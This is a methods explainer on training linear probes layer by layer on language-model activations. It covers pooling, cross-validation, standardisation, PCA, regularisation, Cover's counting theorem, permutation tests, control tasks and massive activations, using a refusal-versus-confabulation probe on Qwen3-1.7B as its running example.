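# Layer-wise linear probes on language models: how the choice of layer and of dimensionality reduction changes measured separability

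## How a linear probe is trained on each layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network to test whether the activations alone can predict a property of the input or of the output to come. With language models, the property is often a behaviour, such as refusing a request, inventing an answer or deceiving the user. Training changes only the classifier and leaves the model fixed. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and plot accuracy against depth, which shows roughly where in the model the property becomes readable. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for networks that classify images. With language models, researchers now often standardise the activations to put them on a common scale, then use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the number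 of dimensions before training the classifier. Both steps can change the probe's accuracy, as can the choice of layer.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector of 2,048 numbers, called its embedding. That vector then passes through 28 layers, also called blocks. Each layer computes an update from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation of dimension d (d = 2,048 here). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

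Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) is a worked example of the common procedure on this model. Small models often face factual questions they cannot answer, and they sometimes decline and sometimes confidently make something up. The paper tests whether the activations just before the first word of the answer already show which of the two will happen.

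### Collecting labelled activations

Training a probe starts with a set of labeled prompts. Kazei compiled 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, many of them about events after the model's training data ends, and had the model answer them. The same model, given a separate grading prompt, then sorted the answers into 235 correct, 147 refusals and 402 wrong. The refusal probe uses only the questions that were refused or answered wrongly, 549 in all. Mistakes in the labels carry over into the probe. A second AI grader with web search agreed with the first on 87% of the questions, and with its stricter labels the refusal probe's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 87.1%.

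The model then processes the prompt once, without generating any text, and the software saves the activation at every layer. Kazei kept 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question, or about 47 million numbers for the whole set.

A prompt of forty tokens has forty activations at each layer, but the classifier needs one vector per example, so the activations must be reduced to one vector, which is called pooling. Kazei used the last token of the prompt. The main alternative is to average over all tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines this as the mean of the probe's scores on the separate tokens, which equals the score of the mean activation because the score is linear. Neither method is better in general. EleutherAI, a research group, compared them on two small Gemma models from Google and found that averaging did better on one collection of datasets and the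 last token did better on another. A third option is to join the activations from several positions end to end. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning, does this with three tokens of 3,584 numbers each to make one vector of 10,752.

### Splitting the examples

A classifier that memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them but fail on new ones, according to the *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library. The researcher therefore holds some examples back for testing. With plenty of data, a single split is enough. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for example, trains on 90% of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tests on the remaining 10%.

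With a few hundred examples, the score from a single small test set is noisy, so most studies use k-fold cross-validation instead. The researcher divides the data into, say, five equal folds, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. The result is the average of the five test scores, and their spread gives some idea of the noise. Kazei's refusal probe is trained on about 439 questions and tested on about 110 in each round, and the folds are stratified so that each has the same proportion of refusals.

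Random folds can inflate a probe's score when a dataset contains variants of the same example. Suppose a dataset contains the same question in ten wordings, and the model refuses all ten. Some wordings will end up in the training part and others in the test part, so a probe can score well by detecting the question's topic and repeating the label that went with it. Keeping all variants of an example in the same fold prevents this. scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* does this, with each group in the test set exactly once. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* groups by the underlying question. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which trains probes to detect motives in descriptions of events, groups by event, so that no probe scores an event from its own training data.

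Kazei stratified the folds but did not group questions by template, so questions from the same template (such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?") can appear in both the training and test data. This probably inflates the raw accuracy a little. It matters less for Kazei's main comparison, between the probe and classifiers that use only the question's text, because those classifiers use the same folds and have the same advantage.

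### Standardising and reducing

Inside each round of cross-validation, the researcher computes the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of every coordinate j over the training activations, and replaces the raw value hⱼ with

zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

After this step, every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, so no coordinate has more influence merely because its values are larger.

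PCA then finds the direction along which the standardised training activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The researcher keeps the first k of these principal components and describes each example by its k positions along them. Kazei reduced each example from 2,048 numbers to 16 because 439 questions are too few to determine 2,048 separate weights. PCA does not use the labels, so the components it drops may include some that matter for the behaviour.

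The means, standard deviations and components must come from the training part alone, and the test part must then go through the same transformation. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* gives an example of each way to get this wrong. In the first, a regression's error rises from 0.90 to 62.80 because the user scaled the training data but not the test data, a mistake that is easy to notice. The second is data leakage, in which information from the test examples influences the fitting and inflates the score. The example has 200 data points with 10,000 random features and random labels, so accuracy should be about 0.5. Choosing the 25 most promising features on the full dataset, before the split, gives a test accuracy of 0.76, while choosing them on the training part alone gives 0.5.

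For probes, leakage through standardisation and PCA should usually be much smaller than in that example because, unlike feature selection, neither step uses the labels. The guide's warning still covers both, and the precaution takes little effort because a scikit-learn pipeline automatically refits every step within each fold. Kazei fitted both steps this way.

### Fitting the classifier

Let x be the vector of k numbers that remains for one example. Logistic regression gives it a score and turns the score into a probability p that the example belongs to the positive class (refusals, say):

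s = w·x + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w is a vector of k weights and b is a single number, the intercept. The classifier predicts the positive class when s is above zero. The points where s equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat boundary in higher dimensions. The vector w is perpendicular to this hyperplane.

To find w and b, code the label yᵢ of example i as +1 or −1 and minimise

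Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (1/2C)·‖w‖²

The first term is the logistic loss. An example far on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to it, and one on the wrong side adds more the farther it is from the boundary. The second term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights. If a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always reduces the logistic loss, so without the penalty the weights would grow without limit.

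C sets the balance between the loss and the L2 penalty, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies the L2 penalty by default with C = 1, so a probe trained with the default settings is penalised. (Version 1.10 deprecates C in favour of alpha, which equals 1/C.) Because the loss is summed over examples, the penalty at a given C has less effect when there are more data. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Fitting the same data with the same settings should therefore give the same probe, apart from rounding.

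If one class is much rarer, the researcher can give its examples more weight. The usual "balanced" weight for a class is the total number of examples divided by twice the number in that class. For Kazei's data, that would be 1.87 for each refusal and 0.68 for each wrong answer, but Kazei weighted all examples equally. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the carried digits in arithmetic, uses balanced weights.

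Standardising, projecting onto components and taking a weighted sum are all linear steps, apart from added constants, so the chain collapses into one direction in the original space of activations. If V is the matrix whose k rows are the principal components, the weight on raw coordinate j is

vⱼ = (Vᵀw)ⱼ / σⱼ

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) makes the same kind of conversion for its 64-component probes and notes that it preserves every score exactly. The converted probe gives no weight to anything outside the components PCA kept.

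### Scoring the probe, layer by layer

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It needs a baseline for comparison when the classes are unequal in size. For example, 402 of Kazei's 549 questions have wrong answers, so a classifier that always predicts "wrong" reaches 0.732. The best refusal probe reaches 0.894, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across folds.

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of the larger class. Scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* defines it as the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the classifier labels correctly. A probe that always predicts "wrong" scores only 0.5. Kazei's probe scores 0.874, and the two figures together imply that it correctly identifies about 83% of the refusals and 92% of the wrong answers.

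AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a slightly misplaced decision boundary doesn't lower it, though it can lower both kinds of accuracy. Kazei's probe reaches an AUROC of 0.944.

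The researcher then goes back to the splitting step and repeats everything at the next layer, with new means, new components and new weights. Plotting the score against layer gives the layer curve, and its highest point marks the best layer for that experiment. For refusal in Qwen3-1.7B the best layer is the last one. Studies fill in the steps in quite different ways:

| Study | Property | Tokens used | Components kept | Held-out data |
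|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazei | Refusal or wrong answer | Last of the prompt | 16 | Five stratified folds |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | Role of written reasoning | Three, joined | 128 | Five folds, grouped by question |
| *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* | Rhetorical questions | Mean, or last | 64 | Separate test split |
| *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* | Stated motive | Answer position | All (no PCA) | Five folds, grouped by event |
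| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | Digits in arithmetic | Several, probed separately | All (no PCA) | Separate test problems |

### Two traps in numbering the layers

Most researchers extract activations with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns them as a list called hidden_states. According to documentation that a user quotes in the Hugging Face forum thread *Hidden states embedding tensors*, the list has one entry for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. A model with 28 layers therefore yields 29 entries, and "layer 0" is the embedding. Chat prompts normally end with the same few formatting tokens whatever the question is, so the layer-0 vector at the last token is identical for every example, and a probe trained on it can do no better than always predicting the larger class. Some code numbers the layers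 themselves from zero, so the output of the layer with index 27 is what a paper may call layer 28.

The last entry can also be misread. Before a model such as Qwen3 converts its last activation into vocabulary scores, it applies a final normalisation, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor. Kazei points out that the library records the last entry after this normalisation, but records the other entries without it. A bump or dip at the end of a layer curve may therefore come from the normalisation rather than the layer.

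Normalising the activations barely changed the accuracy of Kazei's probe, from 88.9% to 89.4%, but it changed the probe's direction a lot. The two weight vectors have a cosine of only 0.49, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Kazei also added each direction, at the same strength, to the model's activations on questions the model had answered wrongly. The direction from the normalised data switched the first word to a typical refusal opening in 92% of cases, compared with 41% for the direction from the raw data.

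### The difference-of-means direction

A direction can also be found with less computation by taking the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. This is called the difference-of-means direction, and the projection of a new activation onto it serves as the score. The method requires no fitting beyond the two averages and has no regularization penalty to choose. Classifying examples would also require a cut-off, but computing AUROC does not.

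A trained probe also accounts for how much examples vary within each class. Suppose two classes differ by 2 units on coordinate A and by 1 unit on coordinate B, but within each class A has a standard deviation of 10 and B of only 0.5. The difference of means points mostly along A, where the classes overlap almost completely. A trained probe gives much more weight to B, which mostly separates them. The trained direction tends towards Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together within a class.

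Kazei found this pattern in the refusal data, where the trained probe's direction and the difference of means are 63° apart (a cosine of 0.46, against roughly 0.02 for random directions in 2,048 dimensions). The difference of means has 96% of its length in the plane of the first two principal components, compared with 47% for the probe. When Kazei translated each direction into vocabulary scores, the probe's top words were nearly all forms of "as", from the model's stock opening "As of my knowledge cutoff". The top words for the difference of means came partly from that opening, but also included words like "current" and "present", which have more to do with the subject of the questions than with refusing them.

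### The first probes

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error on held-out images was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.51 about three quarters of the way up and 0.31 at the end. Separability therefore rose steadily with depth, apart from one tiny reversal. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, but it can hold that information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio attributed the rise to training, which directly pushes the last layer to make the categories linearly separable and makes the layers below more separable only as a by-product.

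Their probes predicted the same categories the network was trained to predict. A probe for refusal or deception in a language model usually predicts something the model was not trained to predict, so there is less reason to expect a steady rise across layers. Kazei's probe for whether a question concerns events after the end of the model's training data performs best at layer 13 of 28.

Some early layers of Inception v3, another image network, have a few million features, so Alain and Bengio fitted each probe on 1,000 randomly chosen features. They did this to limit storage and because a probe with too many features can fit even random labels, which would make its measurements "entirely meaningless".

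## What separability means when dimensions outnumber examples

Alain and Bengio's worry about random labels applies to most probes on language models. Kazei's data has 2,048 coordinates and about 439 training questions, so some hyperplane will almost always separate the questions by label without error, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score at full dimension would therefore not be evidence that the activations are related to refusal.

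### What linear separability means

Take a finite set of points, each with one of two labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls the set linearly separable if there are a vector w and a threshold t such that

w·x > t for every point x in one class, and w·x < t for every point x in the other.

A set of points from two classes is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. This definition covers only the points in the set. It is easy to confuse with three other claims.

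One meaning of separability is that a probe predicts the labels of new examples better than a baseline, which makes the property linearly readable. Separating the training examples does not guarantee high accuracy on new ones. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked whether a hyperplane could separate the training examples of six datasets at each of 28 layers, and found a separating hyperplane in 152 of the 168 cases. (Their search did not always converge, so the true number may be higher.) At the best layer in each of the six models they tested, their probes reached about 99% accuracy on new examples from the Cities dataset, which was separable at 26 layers, but only 72% to 75% on Common, which was separable at 24.

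A much weaker claim is that the activations contain the information in some form. Suppose one class consists of the points (0,0) and (1,1) and the other of (0,1) and (1,0). The coordinates determine the class, which depends only on whether they are equal, but no straight line separates the two classes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the information is nearly always there. If different sentences give different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does.

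The last claim is that the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good score is only evidence of a correlation.

### Cover's counting theorem

There are 2ⁿ ways to give n points one of two labels each. Cover's theorem, which researchers usually cite from a 1965 paper, gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane can separate. It assumes that the points are in general position. In k dimensions this means that no k + 1 of them lie on the same hyperplane, so in a plane no three lie on one line. For hyperplanes with an intercept, the number is

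S(n, k) = 2 · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n−1 choose i)

where (n−1 choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things from n − 1. For four points at the corners of a square, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions put opposite corners in the same class, as in the example above.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take any separable labelling of the first n points. If one of its separating hyperplanes can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point in either class, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that yield two is S(n, k − 1). Hence

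S(n+1, k) = S(n, k) + S(n, k−1)

and repeating this down to a single point gives the formula. Orhan's version has no intercept. Cover's way to add one is to give every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, whose weight then acts as the intercept, so k dimensions with an intercept count as k + 1 without.

The share of labellings that are separable is S(n, k)/2ⁿ, which equals the chance that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most k heads. With k + 1 points or fewer, there are at most k tosses, so the chance is 1 and every labelling is separable. With 2(k + 1) points, there are 2k + 1 tosses, and getting at most k heads is as likely as getting more than k, so half of all labellings are separable.

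| Dimensions (k) | Every labelling separable up to | Half of labellings separable at | Share separable with 439 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 points | 34 points | Under 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 101 points | 202 points | Under 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 2,048 | 2,049 points | 4,098 points | All |
| 4,096 | 4,097 points | 8,194 points | All |

As the number of points grows, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate falls abruptly from nearly all to nearly none. In 100 dimensions, it is over 99.99% for 150 points but only about 0.1% for 250. Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have activations with around 4,096 dimensions, so a perfect training score on a few hundred examples is meaningless.

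Real activations are far from evenly spread, but the theorem requires only that the points avoid exact coincidences, and tiny differences between them are enough. The theorem does not apply at layer 0 when all prompts end with the same token, because the points then coincide.

Cover also considered when a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some of the hyperplanes that separate the training set put it in one class and others put it in the other. If the training points and the new one together number at most k + 1, the new point is always ambiguous. This would be true for a probe on all 2,048 of Kazei's coordinates, so its predictions would depend on which separating hyperplane the penalty selects. A weak L2 penalty selects one close to the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

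An old rule of thumb based on Cover's theorem is to use at most half as many features as examples. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, describes and questions this rule. It seems too strict for penalised probes, because Cover's count treats all labellings as equally likely, while real labels may follow a pattern that a hyperplane with a wide margin can capture even when dimensions outnumber examples.

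### Held-out accuracy and shuffled labels

Testing on held-out examples removes most of the problem. Suppose 549 examples have random, balanced labels, and a probe trains on 439 of them using all 2,048 coordinates and almost no regularization. It will score 100% on those 439 and about 50% on the other 110. The standard error of the held-out score is about 5 percentage points, so 58% on a test set of this size would be only weak evidence that a probe beats chance.

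Held-out accuracy can still mislead if information leaks between the folds, or if the researcher reports only the best of many layers. A permutation test, which repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels, shows what score to expect when there is nothing to find:

1. Shuffle the training labels among the training examples, which keeps the number in each class the same.
2. Refit every step that follows, with the same number of components and the same way of setting the penalty.
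3. Score the new probe on the held-out examples with their real labels.
4. Repeat this N times and count the shuffles, m, that score at least as high as the real probe.

The p-value is (m + 1) / (N + 1). If none of 999 shuffles matches the real probe, the p-value is 0.001. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) follows the first three steps, keeping the number of principal components and the penalty from the main experiment.

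If the score reported for real labels comes from the best of many layers, the score for shuffled labels should too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct, for four models and four styles of writing. With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, about what guessing would give, but the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.497 to 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, which is still above the best-layer scores for shuffled labels, but by a smaller margin than above the 0.488 mean.

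A permutation test cannot establish the study's conclusion that the probe detects correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states". Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything else, including the topic or length of the question, so the accuracy of a probe that relied entirely on topic would also fall to chance.

Shuffling labels only within groups of similar examples can rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes trained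 on the real labels still scored higher than their counterparts trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

### Control tasks

This kind of comparison goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. Their control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it fixed. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence, in training and test data alike. A probe can do well on this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define

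selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and prefer probes that score high on both accuracy and selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

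The larger non-linear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real labels but much better at memorising random ones, though the linear probe also memorises a lot of them.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe there uses it as a shortcut.

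Control tasks suit properties of words because the same words recur in the training and test data. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Most prompts in a study of refusal occur only once, so if each prompt had a random label, memorising the training labels would not help a probe on the test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as random labels for the inputs, which for such data amounts to a permutation test. Control tasks in the original sense are used mainly in studies of words. For example, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses them at each layer of modern language models.

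The method also assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task, which is disputed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested extracting parts of speech by prompting the model instead. Prompting scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation can also help with random labels, because an activation that clearly identifies a word makes that word's random label easy to look up.

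### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations and labels are related in a simple way, a probe can learn the relationship from the first labels sent, and Alice can use fewer bits for the rest.

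In the version that is easier to run, called the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels with no help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Take 100 examples in two classes. The first 10 labels cost 10 bits. Suppose the probe then gives the right label a probability of 0.7 on the next 10 examples, 0.8 on the next 30 and 0.9 on the last 50. These cost 5.1, 9.7 and 7.6 bits, for a total of about 32. Random labels would cost about 100 bits, or more if the probe were confidently wrong.

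The other version, the variational code, is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights plus the number needed to describe the labels given those weights. The two versions gave similar results on ELMo. At its embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the online code was much longer for the control labels (302 kilobits against 173). Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the control task than on the real one, while description length ranked the two tasks correctly for all ten.

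Description length measures how easily a probe can extract a property better than accuracy does, and computing it with the online code only requires retraining the probe on growing subsets of the data. But recent studies that probe for behaviour, such as those above, mostly report held-out scores and compare them with scores on shuffled labels. With a linear probe and a few hundred prompts, that comparison serves most of the purpose of the control tasks.

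### Whether a probe finds a property or learns it

Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes a property or that "the probe just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that the activations reveal about the property. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on it:

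I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here T is the property, R is the activation, H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. A more accurate probability estimate raises the bound, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language, because the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table.

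However, by their own argument, the activations contain as much information as the text, so estimating the amount reveals little about the model. They accept this and propose that research should instead measure how easy the information is to extract. Linear probes and description length are both rough tests of that ease, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) also says that probing aims to measure how easy a property is to decode, which distinguishes it from ordinary classification.

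How easily information can be extracted always depends on the probe and its data, and the penalty alone can make a large difference. Gao and colleagues compared two logistic probes on the same activations and splits. They fixed one probe's penalty at the equivalent of scikit-learn's default, C = 1, and tuned the other's on separate validation examples. Tuning raised accuracy at the best layer by 3.1 percentage points on average, and by 7.6 points for hate speech in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. A low score may therefore mean only that the penalty was too weak.

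The number of examples matters mostly relative to the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for accuracy that depends mainly on this ratio, n/k in the notation above. When they varied the number of training examples in 12 settings, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86, although they picked the most favourable penalty for each setting. Reducing the number of dimensions also raises the ratio.

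A probe can easily extract a property that the model did not learn. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the result labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), small networks with random weights separated two classes of artificial data perfectly, and training left the score unchanged. Showing that training created a representation therefore requires an untrained model as a baseline.

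A probe like Kazei's, with 16 components and an intercept, has 17 adjustable parameters for about 439 questions, far too few to memorise arbitrary labels. If it predicts refusal well on new questions, the activations must already contain a linear pattern that correlates with refusal. That pattern may still reflect the topic or wording of the questions.

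## How standardisation changes the probe

Kazei's 16 components come from standardised activations. PCA on the raw activations would probably have produced a different 16, because PCA selects directions of high variance and standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance. Standardisation also changes how strongly the L2 penalty shrinks each weight.

### What standardisation does to the points

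For a whole activation h, the formula is

z = D⁻¹(h − μ)

where μ holds the training means and D is the diagonal matrix of training standard deviations. Subtracting μ moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin. Multiplying by D⁻¹ squeezes the cloud along the coordinates where it is wide and stretches it along those where it is narrow. The correlation between any two coordinates stays the same, so a cloud that is long and thin along a diagonal remains long and thin.

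Standardisation does not change whether two classes are linearly separable, because every hyperplane in the standardised space converts back to one in the original space. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, about models that process images of traffic. They still standardise, because the variance of the activations differs between layers.

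### Why the penalty makes scale matter

Rescaling the coordinates does not change the predictions of a logistic probe with no penalty, provided the classes overlap enough that the loss has its minimum at finite weights. If every value of one coordinate shrinks tenfold, the best weight for it grows tenfold and the scores stay the same.

If a coordinate's values are divided by ten, its weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect on the score, which makes its L2 penalty a hundred times larger. The fit therefore settles on a smaller increase, and the coordinate contributes less to the score. Suppose two coordinates are equally informative, but A has a standard deviation of 10 and B has one of 0.1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the weight must be 0.1 for A and 10 for B. At C = 1 the penalty is half the squared weight, so A adds 0.005 and B adds 50.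 B's penalty is about a sixth of 304, the total logistic loss of a probe that gives all 439 training questions a probability of 0.5. After standardisation, both weights must be 1, and each adds 0.5.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trains one probe per layer on 2,560-dimensional activations, with C = 0.1, and standardises the activations for this reason. It says that high-variance coordinates dominate the penalty, but "dominate the score" would be more accurate. These coordinates need only small weights, so the penalty mostly restrains the low-variance ones.

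Penalising the standardised weights is equivalent to leaving the activations alone and penalising Σⱼ σⱼ²vⱼ², where vⱼ is the weight on raw coordinate j. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) uses the same equivalence for the elastic net, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to the L2 penalty. Centring does not change the fit if the penalty leaves out the intercept, because the intercept absorbs the shift. *3.4.1 Ridge Regression*, a set of notes on L2-penalised regression, leaves the intercept out of the penalty.

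At full dimension, where some hyperplane almost always separates the training examples, scale matters even without a penalty. Stretching a coordinate changes distances, and therefore which hyperplane leaves the widest gap between the classes. It also affects how the optimiser reaches that hyperplane. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, calls standardisation essential because otherwise the size of raw activations would dominate the optimiser's steps, and accuracy would reflect that size more than how decodable the answer is.

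Converting the weights back to the original space divides each by σⱼ, which enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes how the converted direction can then run along an axis where the activations hardly differ. Jiang found this in Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer language model, after fine-tuning it to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The probe was about 98% accurate, yet the activations varied no more along its direction than along a random one. Removing that direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, but this does not show that the model can do without the property. Removing about 255 directions, found by training one probe after another, cut accuracy by 89% in relative terms, compared with about 1% for as many random directions.

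### Correlations instead of covariances

PCA uses the covariance matrix of its input. After standardisation, this is the correlation matrix of the raw activations, so PCA finds groups of coordinates that vary together, regardless of their original scale.

Suppose coordinate A has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to B and C, which each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. On the raw data, the first principal component is A, which accounts for 99.98% of the variance. On the standardised data, the first component is the sum of B and C, with 60% of the variance, and A comes second with 33%. If the researcher keeps only the first component, standardisation helps the probe when the behaviour depends on B + C and hurts it when the behaviour depends on A.

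Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, note that the components of raw data and those of standardised data cannot be computed directly from each other, and that standardised data often need more components to reach a given share of the variance. Their main argument for standardising is that variables in different units have no common scale. They consider raw PCA reasonable when the units are the same, as in their example of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, where the first two components account for 95.5% of the variance in the raw data and 93.7% in the standardised data. The coordinates of an activation also share a unit, so the case for standardising them depends on how unequal their variances are.

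### A few tokens can hold most of the variance

In many language models the variances are extremely unequal because of massive activations, which are coordinates with values far larger than the rest on a few tokens. Massive activations carry little information about the text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. When that coordinate passes a certain level, the network outputs massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once they appear in Qwen3-4B, their size stays stable through the middle layers, and the affected token's activation points in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

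Massive activations seem to have a function, since they attract attention from other tokens. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they are a by-product of the residual stream being used for too many things. It gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations reappeared in that channel.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance lies along the first principal component. The figures below are for centred but unstandardised activations from the middle layer of each model, over all tokens of up to 128 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at 128 tokens. For GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which have 12 layers, the middle layer is layer 6, counting from zero.

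| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all of the first component's dominance comes from the first token of each passage. In Pythia and Qwen-2.5, dropping the first token barely reduces that dominance, so other tokens must contribute to it. The result for Llama also depends on the special start token that its tokeniser adds. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without that token, the first component still accounted for 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position. Passages of up to 512 tokens gave similar figures.

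Very few tokens can account for most of the variance. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger relative of Kazei's model, the first principal component held 99.7% of the variance. After Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations whose norms were more than five times the median, the first component held 2.9%.

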